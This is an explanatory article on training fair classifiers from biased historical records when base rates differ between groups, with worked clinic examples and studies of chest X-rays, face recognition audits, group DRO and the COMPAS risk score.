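# Learning fair classifiers from biased historical data when base rates differ between groups

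## How past records teach a classifier, and why a gap between groups is ambiguous

A classifier is a rule that assigns each person or item to a class, such as "high risk" or "low risk". Banks, courts, hospitals, tax offices and welfare agencies use classifiers to help decide whom to lend to, release, treat or investigate, and many get the rule by having a computer search records of past cases for patterns. Those records reflect how the institutions behaved at the time. Police patrol some districts more heavily than others, doctors overlook some patients' illnesses, and auditors choose whom to audit. A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. When the records show more of some outcome in one protected group than in another, part of the gap may be real and part may come from how people compiled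 them.

Research on fair classification looks for ways to train useful classifiers on past records without repeating their distortions in new decisions. Reweighting gives some past cases more influence than others during training. Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes before training, or replaces them with a different measure. Fairness-constrained training leaves the cases unchanged and searches only among rules that satisfy a chosen fairness criterion. Any of these methods can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how much of the recorded gap between groups is real, which is seldom clear from the records alone.

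### From past cases to a rule

Suppose a clinic wants to call in people who probably have a certain illness. Its file has one row per person. Most columns are features, which describe the person, such as age, blood pressure, postcode and number of visits. Another column, the label, records whether a doctor has diagnosed the illness, which is the closest thing the clinic has to what it wants to predict. Supervised learning searches for a rule that guesses the label from the features with as few errors as possible on these rows.

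Suppose 100 people on file share the same features and 30 of them have a diagnosis. Calling all 100 ill makes 70 errors and calling them all healthy makes 30, so the rule with the fewest errors calls them healthy. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the general result that the error-minimising rule flags a person exactly when more than half of the people with those features have the label. If a missed illness does more harm than a needless check-up, the cut-off drops below one half. In practice, hardly any two people match on every feature, so the program uses a family of formulas, such as weighted sums of the features, and adjusts the weights until the formula fits the past cases well. The hope is that it will also fit new ones. The formula gives each person a score, and the cut-off turns the score into a decision.

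The clinic wants to know whether a person is ill, which is the true outcome. This procedure instead uses the diagnosis, the recorded label that stands for that outcome in the data. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, write the two as separate functions of the features. The first gives the chance that a person has the outcome, and the second gives the chance that the record contains it. The training labels are sampled only from the second function, and there is no good way to recover the first without an assumption about how the two are related.

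The label is often a proxy, a measure of something related to the true outcome. In the running example of *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022), a university wants to admit students by intellectual potential but has no data on it, so it uses semester grades. If the same potential earns different grades in different groups, the grades have label bias, meaning that recorded labels differ systematically from true outcomes. The university also has grades only for the students it admitted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem, known as selective labels, in which decision makers see outcomes only for the people they accepted.

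A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. When the outcome is an illness, the true base rate is the share who are ill, and the recorded base rate is the share with a diagnosis on file.

### Counting the errors

Say the clinic has records for 1,000 people in group A, of whom 200 were diagnosed, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 100 were diagnosed. It trains a classifier and sets the cut-off somewhat below one half. A confusion matrix counts people by the classifier's prediction and by whether they were diagnosed.

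| | Group A, diagnosed | Group A, not diagnosed | Group B, diagnosed | Group B, not diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 720 | 25 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

The usual rates, and the fairness criteria that ask for those rates to match, all come from these eight counts.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
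|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 200/1,000 = 20% | 100/1,000 = 10% | None |
| Share of the group flagged | 230/1,000 = 23% | 165/1,000 = 16.5% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate: share flagged among people with the outcome | 150/200 = 75% | 75/100 = 75% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people without it | 80/800 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% | Equalized odds (together with the true positive rate) |
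| Share with the outcome among people flagged | 150/230 = 65% | 75/165 = 45% | Predictive parity |

The false negative rate is the share of ill people whom the classifier misses. It equals one minus the true positive rate, so it is 25% in both groups. Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. If the clinic printed "65%" beside the name of everyone it flagged, the figure would be right for group A and about 20 points too high for group B.

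This classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. Better training would not make it satisfy all four, because when base rates differ, a classifier that has both hits and false alarms cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. This conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending.

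Apart from the share flagged, every rate in the table uses the diagnosis column. If that column is wrong, so are they.

### Three histories behind the same file

Group B's recorded base rate is half of group A's. Assume for simplicity that group A's rows are accurate. At least three histories would leave the clinic with exactly this file:

- Accurate records. Group B has 100 ill people, and doctors found them all.
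- Missing labels. Group B has 200 ill people, just as group A does, and doctors never diagnosed half of them.
- Missing people. Group B really has 1,125 members, of whom 225, or 20%, are ill. But 125 of the ill never registered with the clinic, so the file holds 1,000 people and 100 diagnoses.

The last of these is a form of under-representation, in which a group, or one class within a group, appears less often in the data than in the population. Groups and classes can also be over-represented. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible case. The tax administration's selection system disproportionately picked out people without Dutch nationality. The underlying fraud file relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report a foreigner than a compatriot for the same behaviour.

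Favier and colleagues also worked out how each kind of distortion changes individual risks, assuming that the distortion depends only on a person's group and true outcome, not on their other features. When labels go missing, the recorded risk is a linear function of the true risk, and here it is half the true risk. When people go missing, the odds change by a constant factor, here 100/225, or four ninths. For example, a member of group B might have features that give a recorded risk of 30%.

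| History | True base rate in group B | This person's true risk | Fitting correction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | 10% | 30% | None |
| Missing labels | 20% | 60% | Double the recorded risk |
| Missing people | 20% | 49% | Multiply the recorded odds by 9/4 |

With a cut-off of one half, the clinic should call this person in if labels are missing, but not if the records are accurate. If people are missing, the person's probability of illness is close to the cut-off. The true base rate is 20% in both of the last two rows, yet the corrections differ, so the clinic could know that the groups are equally ill and still not know which correction to use.

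Using the records unadjusted can cause mistakes, but so can adjusting them. If half of group B's diagnoses are missing at random, no combination of features in that group can have a recorded risk above 50%. A classifier that can tell the groups apart and minimises errors against the records will then flag nobody in group B, including people who are almost certainly ill. But if the records are accurate, doubling group B's risks would cause the classifier to flag people in that group with a 30% risk but not members of group A with a 45% risk.

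The data can sometimes narrow down the possible explanations for a gap. Favier and colleagues give a toy dataset of 63 men and 37 women that records each person's degree and whether their label is favourable. Every man with a doctorate has the favourable label and no man with only a bachelor's degree has it, which leaves no room for random errors among the men, so their recorded rate of 71% must be about right. The women's recorded rate is 27%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have the favourable label, so random errors can have removed at most a third of the women's favourable labels, and their true rate cannot exceed 41%. Random label errors therefore cannot have produced this dataset from equal base rates. The data do fit the assumption that men and women with the same degree truly earned the label at the same rate, because at every degree level the women's recorded rate is two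 thirds of the men's.

This gain is real but fragile, because it requires the exact risk for every combination of features, which nobody has outside a toy example, and distortion that doesn't depend on those features. Even when a history passes the check, many different amounts of distortion usually remain possible. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) designed measures for detecting bias in a dataset without outside information, but they concede in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from sound data in which the groups differ.

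Testing the finished classifier doesn't help either if the test cases come from the same records. Suppose that 100 of the people recorded as healthy in group B's confusion matrix are ill but undiagnosed. The clinic's table shows the classifier catching 75% of ill people in group B whether or not it flags any of these 100. If they resemble the diagnosed people in every feature, the classifier flags 75 of them too, so 75 of its 90 apparent false alarms are correct. Its true false positive rate in group B is then 15 out of 800, about 2%, against 10% in group A. If instead their records look different, for example because they seldom see a doctor, and the classifier flags none of them, it catches only 75 of 200 ill people, or 37.5%.

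*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found the same kind of failure in programs that trace the outline of an object in a picture. It corrupted the labels on purpose and scored the results against both the clean and the corrupted outlines. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, raising the corruption setting from 50% to 75% shrank the gap between groups measured with the corrupted outlines from 11.4% to 10.0%. The true gap, measured with the clean outlines, grew from 5.5% to 17.0%, so anyone tuning the program to close the gap in the corrupted data would have mistaken the change for progress.

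### What a fairness method takes for granted

If we can't tell from the data which history is true, anyone who corrects the data has to rely on a belief from elsewhere. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) makes this argument formally. It distinguishes three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities a decision maker would like to base decisions on, such as an applicant's grit. The observed space holds what was measured, such as a score on a questionnaire about grit. The decision space holds the outcomes. Each space has a measure of distance between people, so one can check whether two people who are close in one space are still close in the next.

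They define fairness as giving close decisions to people who are close in the construct space. Structural bias means that measurement shifts whole groups relative to one another more than it scrambles people within each group. Non-discrimination means that no such shift occurs between the construct space and the decisions. Because nobody can observe the construct space, we cannot directly check either fairness or non-discrimination, and guaranteeing either one requires an axiom.

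Under one axiom, "what you see is what you get," measurement barely changes the distances between people. If the decision rule also changes them only slightly, the total change is at most the sum of the two, so similar people get similar decisions. Under the other axiom, "we're all equal," the groups look essentially the same in the construct space. If the decision rule gives them nearly the same distribution of decisions, the process as a whole can't have introduced a large shift between groups, however distorted the measurements are.

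Each of the paper's guarantees fails under the other view. A method that equalises outcomes treats similar people differently if the records are accurate and the groups differ, while a method that trusts the records passes on any skew in them. Friedler and colleagues also point out that structural bias can exist alongside a true difference, in which case both axioms are false. Suppose group B has 1,000 people, of whom 150 are ill but only 100 are diagnosed. Trusting the records treats the group's base rate as 10% and equalising treats it as 20%, but the true rate is 15%.

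Either view can be reasonable. A college that wants students who have already reached a high standard may have good grounds to think that school grades and test scores rank applicants correctly, and random noise that affects all groups alike does not undermine that. Overriding accurate records also harms people. If group B truly has less illness, calling in both groups at the same rate gives healthy members of group B check-ups that ill members of group A needed. But sometimes direct evidence shows that a measure works differently for different people. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American test takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

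"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim. On this reading, the groups may differ today, but for reasons outside any individual's control, such as the quality of the local school, and the decision ought to disregard such differences. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but the moral one needs a different justification, which doesn't hold in every setting. A college might reasonably disregard the effects of a bad school, but a clinic that disregarded illness caused by poverty would be neglecting its patients.

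The argument has limits. Even with perfect measurement, a yes-or-no decision cannot meet this definition of fairness, because any cut-off separates people who are almost identical. The two axioms are also extremes, and many positions are possible between them. One is the assumption in the toy dataset, equality among people with the same features. Confusingly, Favier and colleagues also call this assumption "We're All Equal", though it permits groups to have different base rates.

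Still, the central claim holds up well against later methods. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on suitably weighted examples with biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels, except for a change in how often each kind of person appears. The proof assumes that the true labels already satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. If the criterion is demographic parity, the first assumption means that the true base rates are equal. Rateike and colleagues state that they assume potential is equally distributed across groups, and add that this may not hold for some choices of label. In the clinic example, both methods would target a 20% base rate for group B before processing any records.

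### Deleting the group column

Leaving group membership out of the data often fails to stop a classifier from treating groups differently, because other features carry the same information. Barocas and colleagues note that, when they wrote, a visit to pinterest.com was slightly more likely to come from a woman. One such feature says little about a person's group, but many together can predict it well. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve whose average differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. One such feature predicts the group correctly 54% of the time, 100 independent features do so 84% of the time, and 400 about 98%. A program trained to reduce errors will use that information whenever it helps, so it will learn much the same rule as it would with group membership included.

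Ceccon and colleagues measured how strong this redundancy is in datasets commonly used in fairness research. They used the AUC, the probability that a program scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One dataset, Adult, is an extract from the 1994 US census in which 31% of men and 11% of women have a recorded income above $50,000. Its remaining features predict sex with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is 0.998 for a set of chest X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data.

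They then changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable, trained classifiers without the group column, and tested them on unaltered labels. In Adult, changing a fifth of the women's high-income labels widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, and changing all of them widened it to 55. In the X-rays, the gap went from 1 point to 9 and then to 48. In COMPAS, where the other features predict race less well, even changing every such label made no statistically significant difference. These tests treat the original labels as the truth, although their accuracy is in question. That matters little here, because the aim was to see whether a known distortion reaches the classifier without the group column, and it does when the other features predict the group well.

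Removing the features that reveal group membership as well weakens the effect, as Ceccon and colleagues confirmed by removing them one at a time. But those features may be useful for good reasons. A clinic that dropped everything correlated with sex would lose much of what it knows about its patients.

Deleting the group column works as hoped if equally ill people in both groups look alike on file and the features give no hint of the group. The classifier then has to pool them. Suppose a combination of features carries a true risk of 80%, but the records show 80% in group A and 40% in group B. If the groups are equally large, the recorded risk averages 60%, and the clinic calls in everyone with those features. But without the group column, the clinic cannot compute the rates for each group separately, so it cannot find out whether this has happened.

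## Medical and facial images: what happens when a group is scarce in the training data

A classifier can perform poorly for a group even when every label in the training data is correct. Suppose one feature, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, determines whether a person is ill. In the majority group, which makes up 90% of the training data, everyone above 0.5 is ill, while in the minority group everyone above 0.3 is ill. The classifier has to use a single threshold for both groups.

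With 1,000 people and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes no errors in the majority. In the minority, it misses the 20 ill people whose values lie between 0.3 and 0.5, an error rate of 20% for that group. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 would catch at most one or two of those 20 but would wrongly classify nine healthy members of the majority as ill, and the same is true of each further step down to 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the lowest overall error rate, 2%. It would still give the lowest rate if the majority were only 51% of the data.

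The records in this example are accurate, and so are their base rates of 50% and 70%. The minority is scarce among both the ill and the healthy, whereas some datasets lack only one group's positive cases.

If the program is given each person's group, it can use a threshold of 0.5 for one group and 0.3 for the other and make no errors, provided it has enough cases to locate both thresholds. In a file of 200 people, 180 are from the majority and 20 from the minority. If the program puts each threshold midway between that group's highest healthy value and lowest ill value, it will on average misclassify about 0.3% of the majority and 2.4% of the minority.

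### Chest X-rays of men and women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, measured how the scarcity of one sex in the training data affects medical classifiers. They used two public collections of chest X-rays: NIH Chest-XRay14, with 112,120 images of 30,805 patients and labels for 14 diseases, and CheXpert, with 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. From these they built training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. They trained neural networks (formulas with millions of adjustable weights) on each mix, repeated this with 20 random splits, and tested every network on men and women separately.

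The design separates the effect of scarcity from the effects of total data size and differences in recorded base rates. Every NIH split had 48,568 images and every CheXpert split had 27,147, and the male and female sets contained equal numbers of images for each disease.

Networks trained only on one sex did consistently worse on the other sex than networks trained only on that other sex. When one sex supplied a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with an even split. Networks trained on an even split did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone, with no significant difference. The same tendency appeared in both image collections and with three network designs.

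They used the AUC to measure how well the network ranked images with the disease above images without it. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, and in the one-feature example it would be a perfect 1 within each group. A lower AUC for women means that the network ranked women's images less accurately, and moving the cut-off cannot fix that.

Scarcity explains only part of the performance gap between women and men. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, ran a similar experiment with one image per patient, because some patients had as many as 184. The share of women in the training data still affected performance, strongly for some diseases. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, however, networks did better on men in the NIH images even after training only on women, while in CheXpert they did better on women.

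Anatomy is unlikely to be the main cause of a gap that reverses between collections. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image didn't close the gap, though some researchers had suspected that breast tissue obscured women's lungs. When Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the training data came from.

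Errors in the labels may be part of the cause. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such software can misread "no change from previous" as "no finding". When Weng and colleagues selected one image per patient and favoured those labelled as diseased, measured performance rose considerably, which suggests that many images labelled "no finding" do show disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points to another cause. Pneumothorax classifiers were more likely to return a negative result when the image showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A network that relies partly on the drain will miss untreated patients, and adding more women to the training data would not by itself correct that.

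### Faces

The best-known study of scarce groups is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They first examined two existing test collections and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. The first, a US government benchmark of 500 people, included only 22 women with darker skin (4.4%). A program could misclassify a third of these women and lose only about 1.5 points of overall accuracy.

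They then collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women. In April and May 2017 they ran three companies' programs on these photographs.

| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
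| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

These differences are hard to see in overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Picture quality doesn't seem to explain them. The South African photographs were sharp and consistently lit, yet Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in them and no one in the other groups.

It's less certain that scarcity caused the errors, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Face++ misclassified very few darker men, so dark skin alone does not explain its errors. The errors look more like those in the one-feature example, as if the dividing line between "male" and "female" suited lighter faces but was wrong for darker ones. Training data with few darker women could produce that pattern, but the audit could not test whether it did. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up, which found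 that the audited companies had updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps.

Recent audits mostly concern a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The best programs are now very accurate on good photographs, but their false match rates still differ between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises tests by NIST, the US standards institute. Among the ten best programs, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Rates of missed matches varied much less. The ratios may partly reflect differences in cameras and labelling errors between countries, and the chief scientist of one leading company puts the racial difference in practice at about 1.5 times.

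Results also depend on the product and its settings. UK police used a program from Cognitec to search some 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a government-commissioned test found that, at certain settings, the program produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the change a month later.

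Large disparities are not inevitable. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the planned replacement has settings with no significant demographic variation. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reported that a test of another system, from Corsight, also found no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity, although detection rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men.

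It is not yet clear whether better-balanced training data would remove the remaining differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training as one possible cause of uneven false match rates. Programs developed in East Asia have done better on East Asian faces and Western programs better on white faces, which fits that explanation. But the Federation of American Scientists describes the research as conflicting, and images of different groups can differ in other ways even when their numbers are equal. One collection with as many Asian and Indian faces as African and Caucasian ones showed the Asian and Indian faces at a larger size.

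Darker skin also remains scarce in the collections researchers use. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to sort the faces in several popular collections into ten skin tones. None of the collections, including those built for testing fairness, had a significant share of faces in the five darkest tones.

### Three sources of a group's errors

Before collecting more data, it helps to know whether a lack of data is the problem. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into parts with different remedies. If we drew many training sets of the same size and trained a classifier on each, the main prediction for a person would be the one most of these classifiers gave. The optimal prediction is the best possible guess from the available features.

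- Noise is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction.
- Bias is the error from main predictions that differ from the optimal ones. This is a statistical term, unrelated to label bias.
- Variance is the error from individual classifiers that depart from the main prediction because of the particular cases they were trained on.

A group's expected error is the sum of the three, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

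gap = | (noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |.

For yes-or-no predictions, the terms need weights. For instance, variance has a negative weight where the main prediction differs from the optimal one, because a classifier that departs from the main prediction there must agree with the optimal one.

In the one-feature example, a shared threshold gives the minority a bias of 20 percentage points, which more data of the same mix will not reduce. A more flexible rule with separate thresholds removes the bias but leaves the minority with about 2.4 points of variance when it has 20 cases. More cases would reduce that variance. Flexibility can increase error when data are scarce. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, training a separate classifier for each group raised the error rates of both.

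Noise needs a different remedy. If a blood test detects an illness reliably in men but poorly in women, giving the same test to more people will not close the gap, though adding a second kind of test might. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, the expected gap in error can be zero only if the classifier has more information, or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. Without more information, a fairness constraint can equalise the error rates only by adding errors that the classifier could have avoided using the existing features.

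To estimate what more data would achieve, they train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error(n) = α n<sup>−β</sup> + δ

Here n is the number of cases, α and β describe how the reducible error shrinks, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If β is one half, quadrupling the data halves the first term and leaves δ unchanged.

In one of their case studies, which predicted book ratings from review texts, the mean squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Judging by the curves, more reviews of the less represented gender might eliminate that gap. In the Adult census data on income, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the curves projected that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives,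 the classifier missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories might help, since the existing features may explain managers' pay better for men.

A small group doesn't always have the highest error rate. In a hospital study that predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so it would make sense to look for missing features in these patients' data.

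*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly, because the optimal classifier is usually unknown. Variance is easier to estimate, by retraining on resampled data. Noise cancels when researchers compare two classifiers on the same task, so they can tell which has more bias.

Chen and colleagues also set aside historical bias in the labels. If doctors miss half the cases of an illness in one group, more records from the same doctors will make the classifier's estimate of that group's risk more precise, but it will still be too low.

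### Giving the smaller group more influence

When new data are unavailable, one can change how much the existing cases count. Let L(θ, g) be the average loss, a measure of error, over the training cases of group g for a classifier with settings θ. With k groups whose shares of the data are p(1) to p(k), ordinary training chooses θ to minimise

p(1) L(θ, 1) + … + p(k) L(θ, k).

Balanced resampling draws equally from every group, by repeating cases from small groups or discarding cases from large ones. Each share p(g) then becomes 1/k. This leaves the base rate within each group alone, unlike weights that equalise recorded base rates. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks only at the group with the highest loss:

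minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ, 1), …, L(θ, k).

The program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the classifier on the weighted data. The resulting guarantee holds for any mix of the groups, because the average loss across a mix cannot exceed the loss of the group with the highest loss.

Here is what each objective does in the one-feature example, counting every error as a loss of one.

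| Training | Threshold | Majority errors | Minority errors | Overall errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Balanced | Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% down to 0% | 0% up to 20% | 18% down to 2% |
| Group DRO | 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Balancing doesn't determine which threshold to use, because every threshold in that range gives the same average of the two error rates. Group DRO halves the minority's error rate, but among 1,000 people it prevents 10 missed diagnoses in the minority while causing 90 false alarms in the majority. That may be worthwhile if a missed illness does far more harm than a needless check-up. Separate thresholds for the two groups do better than any of these, because the problem here is using one rule for both.

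In real data the trade-off is often much more favourable. Weng and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for chest X-rays in which simple balancing was still among the best, though they stress that balancing does not guarantee equal performance.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for group DRO on standard test collections, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, with few waterbirds on land and few landbirds on water. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy but 62.6% in the worst group, apparently because the network relied on the background. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 90.6% but lowered the average to 92.7%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are scarce, group DRO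 raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 89.3% and lowered the average from 94.9% to 92.6%.

These gains depend heavily on correct labels. Jo and colleagues flipped training labels at random and remeasured accuracy in the worst group for group DRO and their own method, POTER.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
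| 0% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 78.2% |

With 30% of labels flipped, group DRO did little better than chance in the worst group. A high loss can mean that either the classifier or the label is wrong, and group DRO gives the group more weight in both cases. Label errors are especially harmful when groups are defined partly by the label, because they also put cases in the wrong group. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of landbirds on land and 20 of waterbirds on land. After 30% of the labels flip, the group recorded as "waterbirds on land" contains 14 waterbirds and 300 landbirds. If the program forms its groups from the recorded labels, it will give extra weight to a group in which almost all the labels are wrong.

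Label errors confined to one group cause a different problem. If clerks in the one-feature example entered the wrong label for a random 30% of the minority, the minority's recorded error rate would be 30% even at its correct threshold of 0.3. The majority's error rate is at most 20% at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, so the minority's records alone would determine the group DRO threshold. It would move to 0.3, and 180 healthy members of the majority would receive false alarms. Balancing has a related weakness because it multiplies the influence of a small group's wrong labels along with its correct ones.

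A group can easily be both scarce in the training data and poorly labeled. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* cites evidence that annotators outline skin lesions too tightly or too loosely on some skin tones, where contrast is low. Jo and colleagues tested this kind of situation by flipping labels only in the scarce groups. One method they tested, KNN-RAD, is designed to correct wrong labels by comparing similar examples. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the flip rate in the scarce groups rose from 10% to 60%. Above 50%, most of the labels in those groups were wrong.

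POTER still reached 78.3% at the 60% rate. It weights each training case by its resemblance to a small reference set rather than by its loss, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets little weight. But the reference set must have correct labels and known groups. A clinic whose doctors overlook illness in one group could not draw this set from its own records and would have to re-examine a sample of patients.

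## COMPAS: what unequal base rates force

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), that described the COMPAS risk score as biased against Black people. Broward County, Florida, used the score in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. The figures broadly supported both claims, and within months several research teams had traced the conflict to the unequal base rates of Black and white defendants.

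### The figures from Broward County

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, then checked 400 cases and found an error rate of about 4%. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, called a flag below.

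| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Recorded base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share rearrested among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

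Northpointe cited the last row, where the groups are close, and other defenders of COMPAS showed that the scores were calibrated. For example, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again.

The base rates in the table are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) notes that the arrest data ended in March 2016, so a person scored in December 2014 had only about 15 months of follow-up. That person could be counted as rearrested within two years, but not as having gone two years without an arrest. This affects the error rates less, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome.

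Some critics objected that a cut-off above 4 was too low and suggested 7. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found large gaps in error rates at 7. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants' odds of being flagged were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and still 1.7 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

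### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova explained the conflict with one equation. It applies to a group of N people with base rate p, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

- Of the pN people with the outcome, the classifier flags TPR × pN. These are its hits.
- Hits make up a share PPV of all flags, so for every hit there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms.
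- The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome.

N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a classifier has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have the outcome and the classifier flags 300 of them. Those 300 must be 60% of all flags, so the classifier also flags 200 of the 500 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The classifier flags 180 of the 300 people with the outcome and 120 of the 700 without it, a false positive rate of about 0.17. No adjustment to the classifier can make the false positive rates equal while PPV and TPR stay at 0.6 in both groups.

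The equation also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from the base rates. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants. Their odds of rearrest, the base-rate factor in the equation, were 1.63 times as high, their true positive rate was 1.38 times as high, and they had 0.85 times as many false alarms per hit. Multiplying these three ratios gives 1.91. If both groups had had the same PPV and true positive rate, the false positive rate would still have been 63% higher for Black defendants, instead of 91%.

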